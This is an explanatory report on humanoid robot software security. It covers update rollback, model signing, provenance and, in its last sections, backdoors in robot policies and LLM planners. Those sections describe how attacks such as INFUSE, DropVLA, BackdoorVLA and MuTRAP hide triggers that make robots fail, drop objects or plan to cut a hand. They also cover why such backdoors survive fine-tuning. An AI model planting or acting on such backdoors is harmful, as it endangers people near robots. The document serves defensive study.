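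A balance controller may load without errors and still let the robot stumble on its first step, so a successful startup is a poor test of an update. A cautious maker would have the robot shift its weight and take a few steps in its support frame before it deletes the previous version.

### Going back without letting attackers go back

The rules that stop rollback attacks also make it harder for a maker to undo a bad update. Uptane gives each piece of software a release counter, and a computer rejects any version with a lower counter than the one installed. If version 42 makes robots limp, they will still reject version 41 because its counter is lower.

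A maker could leave the counter unchanged from one release to the next, which would make every version interchangeable. An intruder on the Director could then send robots back to any old version with a known flaw, so Uptane advises against this and recommends raising the counter whenever going back would be dangerous. Once the counter has been raised, the maker can undo version 42 only by listing the older software again under a higher counter and signing that list with the offline keys. In the example above, two key holders would have to fetch their keys first, possibly at night and while version 42 is making robots fall.

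The automatic return to copy A is also a rollback, and an attacker may be able to cause it. SWUpdate's method counts failed starts whatever their cause, so someone who repeatedly cuts the power during start-up might make a robot return to flawed software. One remedy is to raise the permanent counter as soon as the new copy passes its tests, which prevents the robot from starting the old one. However, the maker then can't return the robot to the old copy if a fault shows up later.

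Releasing an update gradually limits the damage from a bad one. Uptane's advice is to try new software on reserved vehicles first, and because the Director gives each vehicle its own instructions, a maker can extend the release to a few robots at a time. But small trials miss rare faults. If a fault affects a share f of robots, the chance of seeing it at least once among n robots is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

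A trial with 10 robots has about a 5% chance of revealing a fault that affects one robot in 200. Raising that chance to 95% takes about 600 robots, which may be more than a young humanoid robot company has in service.

Delaying an update that fixes a security flaw is also risky, because attackers can compare the old and new software to find the flaw and then use it against robots that haven't been updated. If anyone in Bluetooth range can exploit the flaw, as with UniPwn, the maker would probably do better to shorten the trial.

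### Putting the rules in a chip

Some small controllers can't check public-key signatures. *Secure and Lightweight Over-the-Air Software Update Distribution for Connected Vehicles* (Plappert and Fuchs, 2023) proposes a system for cars in which a TPM, a security chip that can also hold a robot's identity key, checks the signatures for these controllers.

The maker's server signs the update as usual, and the TPM in the car checks the signature. The TPM then computes a second proof that a small controller can check:

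code = HMAC(K, update)

An HMAC is a code made by hashing a file together with a secret key, here K. The small controller has the same key, so it can compute the code itself and check that it matches the one it received. Unlike an MD5 checksum, an HMAC can't be computed for a changed file without K. The TPM never reveals K, and it makes a code only for an update with a valid signature from the maker.

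Even a genuine update can be installed only under conditions the maker has set, such as a charged battery and an active immobilizer. The controller sends the TPM a fresh random challenge and installs the update only if it gets the right answer. The TPM computes that answer only after other controllers have confirmed that the conditions are met. Because the TPM itself enforces this rule, an intruder who takes over the ordinary software around it can't bypass the check. Plappert and Fuchs compared their design with earlier vehicle update schemes and found none that controlled installation in this way.

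The prototype used a Raspberry Pi, a small hobbyist computer, with a TPM attached. Authenticating an update for one controller took 0.74 to 0.89 seconds, depending on the type of signature, and authorizing the installation took another 0.86 to 1.16 seconds. Doing both for 30 motor controllers, one after another, would take about a minute, not counting the time to write the software to them. That delay is acceptable for a robot already hanging in a frame.

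In a companion paper by Plappert and Fuchs (2023), the controllers report their software versions to the TPM after an update, and the TPM lets the car return to drive mode only if those versions are correct. The same rule could keep a humanoid's legs disabled until all 30 motor controllers report compatible software, which would catch the half-finished update described above.

The TPM can verify which controller sent a report but not whether the report is true. An intruder who controls the computer that reports whether the robot is in its frame can get the TPM to authorize an update while the robot is standing beside a patient.

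### When the mathematics gets old

A signature is secure only if the mathematical problem behind it is hard to solve. RSA, one of the most common kinds, relies on the difficulty of splitting a very large number into its two prime factors. Anyone who can factor the number in a maker's public key can work out the private key and sign updates as the maker. Most other signatures in use today rely on a different problem involving elliptic curves.

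RSA keys become weaker as computers and methods improve. In September 2026, Stephen Weis used Anthropic's Claude to adapt factoring software for graphics processors, and factored an 896-bit number in ten days (Eisele, 2026, *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*). This took about 30 GPU-years of computing, or as much as one graphics processor could do in 30 years. Two months later, Google DeepMind's AI agents, working with cryptographers, found cheaper ways to factor 1024-bit keys and to forge signatures made with them. *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that keys of 2048 bits or more remain secure. Nobody should be building robots with 1024-bit keys now, but a cheap motor controller with an old software library might still have one.

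The next warning, a joint statement that Anthropic (2026) published with OpenAI on 5 December 2026, was broader and much vaguer. It concerned weaknesses that researchers at both companies had separately found in the mathematics of some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies say these pose no immediate threat to the public, but they are moving their own systems to newer methods by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned.

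Anthropic and OpenAI did not name the algorithms affected by the encryption flaws their models found. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) notes that the US government's messages were hard to reconcile. Three agencies jointly reported no immediate and widespread threat, while the National Security Agency, in a separate notice the same day, called the discoveries a significant threat to systems protecting sensitive information. Without knowing which algorithms are affected, a robot maker can't tell whether its update signatures are among them, and would be unwise to assume they aren't.

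The main candidate to replace them is ML-DSA, a signature method that the US standards agency NIST chose because it should resist both quantum and ordinary computers. It relies on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. The joint statement describes NIST's new standards as unaffected. *Post-Quantum Secure Over-the-Air Update of Automotive Systems* (2023) tested ML-DSA's predecessor, Dilithium, for signing car updates. The tests ran on a real vehicle network processor, a much more powerful chip than a motor controller.

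Signature size is one obstacle for the smaller chips. The smallest ML-DSA signature is 2,420 bytes, compared with 64 for a common elliptic-curve signature. CAN FD, a type of wiring common in cars and robots, carries at most 64 bytes per message, so the ML-DSA signature takes 38 messages instead of one. This is tolerable for an occasional update, though the controller also needs enough memory to check the signature.

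On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published a new theoretical way for a quantum computer to attack ML-DSA. Martin (2026), in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, reports that a panel of cryptographers estimated the attack would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations, which no machine could ever perform. The panel still advised using the highest security level available and combining methods that rely on different mathematics.

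A maker that follows this advice has to choose its signature thresholds carefully. Requiring signatures from two of three keys protects against the theft of one key, but if all three use the same algorithm and someone breaks it, the attacker can forge all three signatures. Replacing one of the three with an ML-DSA key doesn't help, because the two remaining old keys are enough to approve an update. If the maker uses two elliptic-curve keys and two ML-DSA keys and requires three signatures, an attacker who breaks either algorithm can forge only two. The maker can also lose any one key and still publish updates.

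TUF doesn't require a particular signature algorithm, so a maker can switch to a new one in stages. First it sends an update, signed with the old algorithm, that enables robots to check the new signatures. Then it publishes a root file that lists the new keys, and later one that drops the old keys. The update has to come first because robots can't check the new signatures without it. Once attackers can forge the old signatures, a robot that missed the change can't tell the maker's update from a forgery, so someone has to update it in person.

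Secure boot is harder to change because the first signature check is built into the chip. A humanoid built in 2027 that works for ten years will still use that check in 2037. The software that loads after it can change only while the maker supplies updates, and how long that lasts depends on the law and the sales contract as much as on engineering.

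## Where do learned policies and downloadable skills come from, and can their origin be checked?

A robot maker's update system protects the software that the maker releases. Learned policies and downloaded skills often reach a robot by other routes, and several organizations may have changed them on the way. The people, companies and tools that produce, change or deliver a robot's software make up its software supply chain. An owner who wants to know whom they are trusting needs a policy's provenance, which is a checkable record of where the file came from and how it was made.

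### From a person's movements to a file on the robot

Many learned policies start with a person steering a robot. The *LeRobot documentation* describes the usual sequence for this open-source robot-learning library from Hugging Face, whose website hosts models and datasets. An operator controls the robot with a second arm, a keyboard or a phone, and the library saves each demonstration as video plus the operator's actions. A training program then adjusts a neural network until it produces similar actions from similar pictures.

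Most laboratories cannot record enough demonstrations to train a VLA from scratch, so they start from a base model that a larger company trained on data from many robots. NVIDIA trained its GR00T N1.6 model on recordings from two humanoids, Fourier's GR-1 and Unitree's G1, and from Agibot robots, pairs of YAM arms and DROID, a public dataset made with a single robot arm. Some of the training data was synthetic, according to NVIDIA's *GR00T-N1.6-3B*. A laboratory or robot company then fine-tunes the base model by continuing its training on a smaller set of recordings of its own robot and task.

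The fine-tuned checkpoint may still be too slow for the robot's computer, so somebody converts it to run faster. Jetson AI Lab's *Isaac GR00T N1.7 on Jetson Thor* explains how to prepare a newer GR00T model for a Jetson, partly by storing many of its numbers in four bits each. The conversion cut the time for one run from 125 to 39.9 milliseconds.

Third parties also convert models to other formats. The company Physical Intelligence published its π0.5 base model only in the format of JAX, a programming library. *pi0.5 base*, a page on Hugging Face, offers a third party's conversion for PyTorch, a more widely used library. The page lists the conversion program and its exact version, and states that the conversion changed no weights (the model's trained numbers). It also lists two small files that were not in the original.

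| Stage | What exists | Who can alter it |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | Video and recorded actions | Operators, people who sort the data, the site that hosts it |
| Base model | Weights and settings | The company that trains it, its cloud provider, the hosting site |
| Fine-tuned checkpoint | New weights and often new settings | The laboratory or robot company, and anyone with access to its training computers |
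| Converted file | A faster or differently formatted copy | Whoever runs the conversion, and the programmers of the conversion tool |
| Installed policy | The copy that the robot loads | The store or server that delivers it, the owner, an intruder on the robot |

A harmful change at one stage can survive all the later ones, and people at those later stages have little chance of noticing it by examining the model. Google (2025) calls models "an uninspectable collection of weights". A programmer may spot a suspicious line in a walking controller's code, but nobody can tell from reading three billion numbers that the arm will swing too far.

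### Skills from an app store

Owners of a G1 can also download a skill instead of training one. Unitree began a public test of its app store, UniStore, in December 2025. The test started with three skills, including a set of Bruce Lee's martial-arts moves, as Liao (2025) reported in *China's Unitree Robotics Launches Public Beta Testing of World's First Humanoid Robot*. Users connect the robot through a phone app and install a skill with one click. They can also upload models they have trained themselves, and EHangzhou's *Humanoid robots get an app store, lowering barrier to play, creativity* (2025) mentions work movements as well as dances. Unitree's rival AgiBot had introduced a similar platform, Link Craft, two months earlier.

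Unitree's UniStore opened fully on 7 May 2026. CnTechPost's *Unitree opens UniStore platform to accelerate humanoid robot app ecosystem* lists dancing, boxing and striding among the first skills and notes that the robot needs a minimum system version.

Unitree may check what people upload to its robot app store, but public accounts of the store do not describe how. In December 2025, TechRadar's *Now there's a robot app store* said it was unclear whether Unitree would vet uploads as Apple does. In May 2026, Humanoid.guide's *Unitree launches humanoid robot motion App Store for robot skills* noted that the launch report it relied on gave no review procedures or update policies.

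The most detailed account comes from RoboStore, a company that sells Unitree's robots. Its *Unitree Launches Public Beta of Its App Store for G1 Humanoid Robots* outlines the store's developer manual, which covers building packages, uploading them and managing versions. The outline doesn't mention security review, signatures or isolation of a skill from the rest of the robot. Rules on these points may exist, but a hospital can't rely on them without reading them. RoboStore also expects a downloaded skill to feel the same to use as a built-in one, so the user may get no reminder that an outside developer wrote it.

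Much more is public about the store for Reachy Mini, a desktop robot from Hugging Face with a moving head and two antennas but no arms or legs. The store had about 200 apps when it launched in May 2026, and Axios' *Hugging Face launches robot app store* reported that anyone could add one. An app needs only a particular tag in its description file to appear there, according to Hugging Face's *Building & Publishing Apps*. A tool checks the app's structure and entry points to see whether it will start, but doesn't check whether it is safe. Hugging Face's *Apps* shows that developers can turn off the check that runs before publication.

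Developers can also ask to have an app added to an official list. Hugging Face's *Make and publish your Reachy Mini App* says that staff from Hugging Face and Pollen Robotics, the company that developed the robot, will review the app. But owners can install any community app from the robot's control page, whether or not it has been reviewed.

Each Reachy Mini app runs as a separate process, only one app can run at a time, and the robot returns to its default position when the app exits. These measures do not sandbox the app, which would mean restricting what it can access outside itself. On the wireless version, all apps share one Python environment, so installing one app can replace a library that another depends on. Every app also inherits the environment variables of the robot's main control program, and programmers often store passwords and access tokens in such variables. The documentation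 describes neither a sandbox for apps nor a signature check.

Hugging Face relies on openness instead. Its post *Introducing the agentic robotics appstore for 10,000 Reachy Minis* (2026) explains that every app is a public code repository that anyone can read, copy and audit, and argues that closed stores have limited what people may build for their own devices. A hospital with a programmer on its staff would be better off with readable code than with an undocumented review. But the same post celebrates a 78-year-old executive who had never programmed and used an AI model to write an app. Most people in that position can't audit anyone's code, including their own. And when an owner updates an app, the robot installs the newest version, so someone who read the earlier code may now be running code they haven't read.

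A malicious app on a Reachy Mini could do little physical damage. The app's access to a camera and microphone matters more, since some of the store's apps work as baby monitors. The same arrangement would be reckless on a G1, which has arms and legs.

### Packages that other people maintain

Many robots also depend on ROS software from volunteers and small companies. Developers often install it as a container image, which bundles a program with everything it needs to run. *Seeing is Not Believing* (Shen, Geng and colleagues, 2026) counted 4,429 ROS-related images on the container service Docker and 5,322 repositories on the code-hosting site GitHub. The survey covers ROS software in general, not just software for humanoids.

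Image downloads are concentrated among major verified publishers, such as the ROS project itself, which received 89.8% of the 74.7 million total. The remaining 4,400 or so images were downloaded 7.6 million times, an average of about 1,700 each. The repositories are more scattered, and belong to 3,636 owners. Only 76 repositories are marked as official, and more than 2,000 have fewer than five stars, which GitHub users give to projects that interest them.

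Shen and colleagues infer that an attacker would have a plausible way to spread a tampered package, not that third-party packages are malicious. This modest claim seems right. The figures can't show how many robots are exposed, because an automatic testing system may download the same image thousands of times, while a robot may download it once and use it for years. The 89.8% doesn't measure safety either, because an attacker who takes over a verified publisher's account reaches far more users than an unknown publisher could.

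Developers can protect themselves a little by requesting an image by its hash, which always refers to the same image even if a name such as "latest" is later reassigned to a different one. They still need a reason to trust the image they chose.

### Model files that run code

Opening a model file can run an attacker's program. Python's built-in method for saving objects, called pickle, stores instructions for rebuilding them. Some of those instructions can call functions, which is necessary for restoring complicated objects. An attacker can therefore make a file that calls a function to run system commands. The robot's computer runs those commands with the permissions of the program that opened the file, before the policy proposes any motion.

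PyTorch traditionally saves checkpoints with pickle. Since version 2.6, released in January 2025, its loading function has accepted only a limited set of object types by default. Users can turn this restriction off, and some older checkpoints won't load until they do.

Safetensors, a format that Hugging Face developed, stores model weights without any executable instructions. The file begins with a header that lists the name, shape, number type and position of each block of weights. The rest is plain numbers, which the loading program copies into memory.

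Using the safetensors format removes one way of attacking the computer but does not make the policy trustworthy, because the file can still contain harmful weights. A repository may also include Python code alongside its safetensors weights, for example to define an unusual network, and that code runs if the user allows it. For app-store skills, the format often makes no difference, because a Reachy Mini app is itself a program.

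### Signing a directory of files

A policy is a directory of files that work together, so a signature on one of them leaves the others open. The OpenSSF Model Signing specification (OMS), from an industry group for open-source security, covers the whole directory with a single signature. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025) describe the format in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*. The signing program hashes every file and writes the results into a list called a manifest. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* explains that each entry pairs a file's path with its hash. In simplified form, the publisher then computes

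signature = Sign(private key, H(path₁, H(file₁), …, pathₙ, H(fileₙ)))

where H is again the hash function. A change to any listed file then shows up as a mismatch with the manifest. The signature is in a separate file, so publishers don't have to repackage their models.

OMS works with ordinary keys and certificates, or with Sigstore, an open-source service for people who don't want to guard a private key for years. To use Sigstore, the publisher logs in with an existing account, such as an email account. Sigstore issues a certificate, valid for a few minutes, that ties the account to a new key, and it records the signature in a public log that nobody can change undetected. The publisher can then discard the key. Someone who takes over the account can still sign in the owner's name, but the log entry gives the owner a chance to notice.

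Anyone can get such a certificate for their own account, so a valid signature alone doesn't show that a model comes from a trusted publisher. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* shows that the person checking a model has to state whose signature they expect. A robot therefore needs a list of accepted publishers, and somebody has to decide who is on it.

Maruseac and colleagues call OMS ready for adoption, but their announcement gives no figures on its use. In May 2026 the newest release of the signing library was still Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), which its developers label "alpha" (an early version). One humanoid policy on Hugging Face was uploaded as 13 files, none of which is a signature. Its publisher could have posted a signature elsewhere, but a robot that downloaded those files would have had no signature to check.

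### A manifest for one policy

A manifest for the hospital's hypothetical handover policy might contain the entries in the table below. The humanoid policy on Hugging Face has files for every entry except the parent model.

| Entry | What the manifest fixes | What an attacker could do if it were missing |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The hashes of two large files | Replace the policy with another one |
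| Configuration | The hash of the settings file | Swap the left and right cameras, for example |
| Action-scaling values | The hash of the statistics file | Make every movement larger or smaller |
| Robot type | The hash of a file naming the G1 and its hand model | Run movements meant for a different body |
| Parent model | The hash of a file that identifies the base model and its manifest | Hide which base model the policy came from |

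Before loading the policy, the robot checks the manifest's signature and whether the signer is on its list of accepted publishers. It then hashes each file and compares the result with the hash in the manifest. It should also refuse any file that the manifest does not list. For example, the two extra files in the converted π0.5 model contain action-scaling values, which a loading program could pick up if it looked in the wrong folder.

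These values need protection because a network's output is not yet a movement. Networks learn best from numbers of similar size, so training software subtracts the average μ from each recorded action and divides by the standard deviation σ, a measure of how widely the actions vary. On the robot, another program reverses this:

action = μ + σ · output

Developers often store the normalization statistics, μ and σ, in a separate file. Hugging Face's *Normalization statistics*, a copy of the instructions for Physical Intelligence's models, explains that developers compute them from the training data and store them beside the checkpoint. A LeRobot policy on Hugging Face also keeps them in a separate file, and the page for another policy there warns that its actions will be wrong without them.

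The standard deviation σ can differ a lot between datasets. *π0.5-DROID fine-tuned on the bussing task*, a model page on Hugging Face, describes a robot arm that clears tables. Its operators moved it slowly, so σ for the joint speeds was between 0.03 and 0.05, compared with 0.15 to 0.31 in the DROID dataset. Fine-tuning worked about equally well with either set of statistics, as long as the robot ran with the same set used in training.

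Suppose the handover policy was trained with σ = 0.04 radians per second for the shoulder and μ = 0, and the network outputs 1.5 for one second. The shoulder turns 0.06 radians, or about 3 degrees, and a hand 60 centimetres away moves 3.6 centimetres. An attacker then replaces the statistics file with one where σ is 0.20. A signature that covers only the weights is still valid, because the weights haven't changed, but the shoulder now turns 17 degrees and the hand moves 18 centimetres. That could be enough to push the box of medicine into the nurse's chest.

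The next picture would show that the arm had gone too far, but the policy's correction would also be five times too large. A limit on the joint's angle might not help either, because 17 degrees is an ordinary movement for a shoulder.

Someone could also use the wrong file by accident. In *I would like to know the normalization parameters of the base model*, a question on Hugging Face, a user wanted to run a converted π0.5 model outside LeRobot but could not find the scaling values in the download. Someone in that position may well take them from another copy of the model.

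LeRobot used to store these values among the weights. The *LeRobot documentation* now describes a program that moves them into separate files. After that change, a signature on the weights alone would no longer protect the scaling.

### Why each new version needs its own signature

Fine-tuning changes the weights, so they no longer match the hashes in the base model's manifest. The check should fail, because NVIDIA can't vouch for a hospital contractor's later training. The contractor has to sign the new version and take responsibility for it. Some fine-tuning methods leave the base weights unchanged and put the changes in a small additional file. The base model's signature then stays valid, but the additional file can change the robot's behaviour just as much, so it needs a signature too.

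The new manifest should also record the policy's lineage, the chain of models from which it descends. If researchers later find a fault in a base model, the hospital can look up which of its robots use a descendant. Without that record, it would have to ask every supplier, and some may not know. OMS reserves a section for lineage notes but did not yet support it when Maruseac and colleagues wrote. A publisher can instead write the parent's name and hash in a text file and include that file in the manifest, as in the table above.

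Conversion needs the same treatment. When somebody only changes a file's format, as with the π0.5 model, others can repeat the conversion and compare the results. Compression to four bits is harder to confirm because it changes the model's numbers. NVIDIA's conversion software may also produce slightly different files on each run. Owners often run this software on the robot itself, because the converted file works only with a particular kind of chip. The supplier then can't sign the final file in advance, so the robot has to check the signed original, convert it and protect the result.

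Sharif's draft proposal for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, would require signatures for the training data, the full weights, the compressed weights and each deployment.

### Records of how somebody made the policy

A manifest identifies the files and their signer but contains no evidence of how the policy was trained. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) defines levels of such evidence. At level 1, the publisher provides a record of how it built a file. At level 2, a hosted service must build the file and sign the record. At level 3, the service must also separate builds from each other and prevent them from accessing its signing key, so that a dishonest developer can't easily forge a record.

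These records usually follow a format from in-toto, an open framework that can also connect several steps. The project's owner signs a plan that lists each step and the people or programs allowed to perform it. Whoever performs a step then signs the hashes of the files it received and the files it produced. For the handover policy, the training step must receive the same files that the recording step produced. If somebody adds 50 demonstrations between the two steps, the hashes won't match.

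Signed records of origin are much better established for ordinary software than for models. npm and PyPI, the main registries for JavaScript and Python packages, already accept signed build records, though many packages have none. For models, *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, lists support for signed provenance records as a goal for future releases of the OpenSSF library.

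Training is also harder to verify than an ordinary build. With enough care, a sceptic can recompile source code and get exactly the same file, but retraining a policy usually produces slightly different weights, because graphics processors add numbers in varying order and the tiny differences grow. Retraining may also cost thousands of dollars, so in practice the hospital has to trust the service that signed the record.

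A bill of materials for an AI model lists the datasets, base model and software libraries that went into it, along with their licences. The two most common formats for software inventories, SPDX and CycloneDX, both have fields for models and datasets, but filling them in is difficult. NVIDIA names the robots and datasets behind GR00T N1.6 and gives each one's share, but a hospital cannot confirm from the weights that the list is complete. OpenSSF and the Coalition for Secure AI are working to include details such as data sources and training hardware in OMS signatures. A signature would prevent others from changing the list, but it would not prevent its author from leaving something out.

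Even complete and accurate records would prove only who made the policy, from what and with which tools. Suppose one of the contractor's own operators records 50 handovers in which the robot gives the medicine to anybody wearing a red lanyard. The operator has permission to record, the hashes match at every step, and the contractor signs the result. The robot would accept the policy, and the policy's records would not show that it had been trained to treat a red lanyard as enough to receive the medicine.

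## What can a correctly signed policy still hide?

The contractor's validly signed policy, which gives medicine to anybody wearing a red lanyard, contains a backdoor, and the lanyard is its trigger.

To define a backdoor precisely, let f₀ be an honest policy and f_b a version of it with a backdoor. If x is an ordinary input (camera pictures, an instruction and the robot's joint positions) and x′ is an input that contains the trigger, then

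f_b(x) ≈ f₀(x)

f_b(x′) = y*

where y* is the action the attacker has chosen. The first condition keeps the owner from noticing anything wrong. Many published attacks settle for less than the second, and only make f_b(x′) different enough from f₀(x′) to spoil the task.

The contractor's operator could plant the lanyard backdoor with only permission to record demonstrations. A company that trains models for customers has more power, because it can also change the weights and the training method. The publisher of a base model, or anyone who takes over the publisher's account, can affect every policy derived from that model. A contractor who fine-tunes a base model that has been tampered with would then sign the resulting policy in good faith.

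### A backdoor that survives fine-tuning

An early study of backdoors in VLAs, *BadVLA* (2025), assumes the attacker runs a training service. The attacker knows the model's design and weights and controls its training, but can't influence the robot after delivery. The main tests used OpenVLA, an open-source VLA, in LIBERO, which simulates tabletop tasks for a robot arm. The triggers were a block of pixels, a red mug and a red stick.

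Without a trigger, the backdoored models completed 93% to 100% of their tasks, about as many as the untouched model. With a trigger in view, they completed at most 5%. The arm usually started along the right path and then drifted, which an observer could easily mistake for clumsiness. In SimplerEnv, another simulator, the completion rate of a model called SpatialVLA fell from 70% to zero.

A customer who buys such a model will often fine-tune it on clean recordings, which might remove the backdoor. *Inject Once Survive Later* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) presents INFUSE, an attack designed to survive this fine-tuning. The attacker controls a base model until its release, but never sees the customers' data and can't change the model afterwards. The team put backdoors into three models, fine-tuned them on clean data as a customer would, then showed them the trigger, an everyday object such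 as a blue mug. They repeated the test with BadVLA for comparison.

| Where the team tested | Model | Attack success, INFUSE | Attack success, BadVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO simulator | OpenVLA | 95.3% | 31.7% |
| LIBERO simulator | π0.5 | 85.9% | 45.2% |
| SimplerEnv simulator | SpatialVLA | 91.7% | 39.4% |
| A real Franka arm on a table | OpenVLA | 79.8% | 36.6% |

The two papers disagree about whether BadVLA survives fine-tuning. According to *BadVLA*, the attack survives when the model learns new LIBERO tasks from clean data, with average success between 90.6% and 97.9%. Zhou and colleagues measured 31.7% in the same simulator. They argue that BadVLA works only if the attacker can also influence the customer's fine-tuning, but the two teams' procedures differed in other ways, and each team was testing its own invention. An owner should assume that a backdoor can survive fine-tuning,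 since INFUSE's backdoor survived it on three models and a real robot arm.

### Why fine-tuning doesn't remove it

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights to reduce its errors on the customer's recordings. If no recording shows the backdoor's trigger, the model's wrong response to it never produces an error, so fine-tuning does not target that response. Weight changes that reduce other errors can still remove the backdoor by accident.

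How likely a backdoor is to survive fine-tuning depends on where in the model it sits. Zhou and colleagues compared models before and after ordinary fine-tuning and found that the vision and language parts changed 100 to 1,000 times less than the action head, the last part of the network, which produces the movements. This makes sense because a base model can already recognize a mug and understand an instruction, while a new robot or task needs different movements.

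The team then tested this explanation by placing backdoors in different parts of OpenVLA. After clean fine-tuning, attacks succeeded 10.8% of the time when the backdoor was in the parts that change most, 42.2% when it was spread over the whole model, and 95.3% when it was in the stable parts. A customer could try to retrain the vision and language parts more heavily, but would risk damaging the general abilities that made the base model worth having.

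### What the success figures measure

"Attack success" sounds as if the robot did something the attacker had planned. In both of these papers it means that the robot failed at its task. The formula is

attack success = min(1, (1 − T_b / T₀) × N_b / N₀)

T_b and T₀ are the task success rates of the backdoored and the untouched model with the trigger in view, and N_b and N₀ are their success rates without it. The first factor is high if the trigger makes the backdoored model fail at the task. The second lowers the score if that model also performs badly without the trigger, since an owner might then notice.

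In one task, the Franka arm had to knock over an object. The untouched model succeeded in 45% of runs with the trigger and 46% without it, while the backdoored model succeeded in 8% with it and 44% without it. The attack's score is the share of successes lost with the trigger multiplied by the share kept without it, which is (1 − 8/45) × 44/46, or about 79%. Because the score depends only on how often the robot completes the task, it doesn't distinguish a robot that freezes from one that hits somebody.

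The untouched model was also poor at these tasks. Averaged over all three, it succeeded in only 29% of runs with the trigger in view, and the backdoored model in about 5%. The attack success of 79.8% therefore corresponds to a rise in the failure rate from 71% to about 95%, which is a real effect but much less dramatic than the headline figure. The LIBERO result is stronger, because the success rate fell from about 95% to 3%.

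### Other triggers and more precise harm

A trigger doesn't have to be visible. *State Backdoor* (Guo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses the pose in which a robot arm starts its task. The attacker can alter some of the training recordings but knows nothing about the model, and later sets the arm's joints to the chosen pose, as a maintenance technician could. The team tested five models on a real SO-101, a cheap 3D-printable arm, with 100 runs per task. Between 89.5% and 98.3% of runs from the trigger pose failed, while the backdoored models did nearly as well as untouched ones from the normal pose.

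Guo and colleagues also suggest a legitimate use. The owner of a dataset could hide such a response in it as a watermark, then later test whether someone else's model had learned from the data. In their tests, this identified the right pose on the first guess 97.3% of the time. A hospital should therefore ask its suppliers about watermarks, because even an honest publisher may have added one to the recordings.

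Small errors can also do the damage. Many policies compute a run of movements from one picture and carry out the run before looking again. If each movement is a change from the previous position, an added error δᵢ at each of K steps accumulates to

E = δ₀ + δ₁ + … + δ_(K−1)

*SilentDrift* (Xu, Shang and colleagues, 2026) describes a backdoor that adds a small error to each step, so that 1 millimetre per step becomes 5 centimetres after 50 steps. The arm moves smoothly and narrowly misses its target, so a check for sudden jerks would not catch the attack. On the LIBERO benchmark, the trigger reduced one model's success rate by 93.2% and another's by 92.7%. The attack was much weaker against a policy that used a new observation after every movement, though this requires more computing. A policy that outputs absolute joint targets, like the one Shao and colleagues ran on a G1, should be less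 vulnerable because an error in one target doesn't carry over to the next.

Other attackers want one particular action. *DropVLA* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) made the gripper open while it was holding something. In LIBERO this worked about 99% of the time, usually within a hundredth of a second, even when the attack altered only 0.31% of the recordings, or one or two out of 432. On a real Franka arm it worked in 20% of 200 trials, probably because the camera's view shifts as the arm moves, so the trigger appears in a different part of the picture from where the model learned it. In the simulator, moving the trigger to the middle of the picture cut one version's success rate from 99.5% to 0.5%.

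*Backdoors in Learning-Based Industrial Robotic Arm Manipulation* (2026) used common workshop objects as triggers. When one was in view, the arm dropped a screw or a piece of solder wire while lifting it. Without a trigger, the policy completed up to ten out of ten runs.

Making a robot carry out a whole sequence chosen by the attacker is harder than making it fail. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *AttackVLA*, tested earlier attacks on three models under the same conditions and found that BadVLA made nearly every task fail. Their own attack, BackdoorVLA, replaces the requested task with another, such as throwing the food away instead of putting a cup on a plate. It worked 58.4% of the time on average in the LIBERO simulation benchmark, but only 19% to 44% of the time on the set with the longest tasks, depending on the model. On a real Franka arm, it succeeded in half of the trials.

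| Attack | Trigger | What the attacker must control | Tested on | Effect of the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadVLA | An object or a patch in the picture | The whole training process | Simulators | At most 5% of tasks succeed |
| INFUSE | An everyday object | The base model before release | Simulators, Franka arm | About 3% of tasks succeed in LIBERO, 5% on the arm |
| State Backdoor | The arm's starting pose | Some training data, and later the pose | Simulator, SO-101 arm | 89.5% to 98.3% of runs fail on the arm |
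| SilentDrift | A small patch in the picture | Some training data | Simulator | Success rate falls by about 93% |
| DropVLA | A coloured mark or a small cube | Some training data | Simulator, Franka arm | Gripper opens: about 99% in the simulator, 20% on the arm |
| BackdoorVLA | An object together with a phrase | Some training data | Simulator, Franka arm | Chosen sequence: 58.4% in the simulator, 50% on the arm |

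These rows don't form a ranking, because each team chose its own tasks and its own definition of success.

### The knife demonstration

*Nightmare Humanoid Robot Scenario* (Koetsier, October 2026) reports that researchers at IROS 2026, a large robotics conference, showed that a single word had made a robot attack a "human" hand with a knife. The article presents this as a warning about humanoids in the home and puts the attack's success rate near 100% "across various robot models".

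*MuTRAP* (Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues, Binghamton University, 2025) demonstrates a backdoor in a robot's planner, not in a policy that produces movements. The robot was an industrial arm on a wheeled base, facing a table with toy fruit, a toy knife and a toy hand. When someone asked it to serve an apple and added a nonsense word, the planner produced a plan to put the apple on a cutting board, pick up the knife and cut the hand, and the robot carried it out. A second recording, on the page *Demo Videos of MuTRAP*, shows the same compromised planner completing an ordinary task when the word is absent.

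Al Nahian and colleagues tested seven language models and measured attack success as the share of the harmful steps that appeared in the models' written plans. Success was between 97.3% and 100%. The steps count equally, so a plan that finds and grabs the knife but never cuts anything still scores two thirds. For the physical robot, the paper reports only the demonstration and gives no success rate.

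The threat is still partly realistic, because the attacker changed only the small set of tuned numbers that each robot adds for its own domain. The large language model, which robots in this design share on a server, was unchanged, so an owner who checked its signature would find nothing wrong. This is another reason to sign the small files that contain the tuned numbers too. The layers below the planner would not necessarily stop the attack, since picking up a knife is a normal movement for a kitchen robot.

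### Defences tested so far

Several of the teams also tried to remove or weaken their own backdoors.

| Defence | Attack | Attack success before | Attack success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compressing pictures to 20% quality | BadVLA | 98.8% | 97.7% |
| Compressing pictures to 20% quality | INFUSE | 95.3% | 87.5% |
| Adding noise to pictures | BadVLA | 98.8% | 94.1% |
| Adding noise to pictures | INFUSE | 95.3% | 91.5% |
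| Resetting a fifth of the model's modules | INFUSE | 95.3% | 90.4% |
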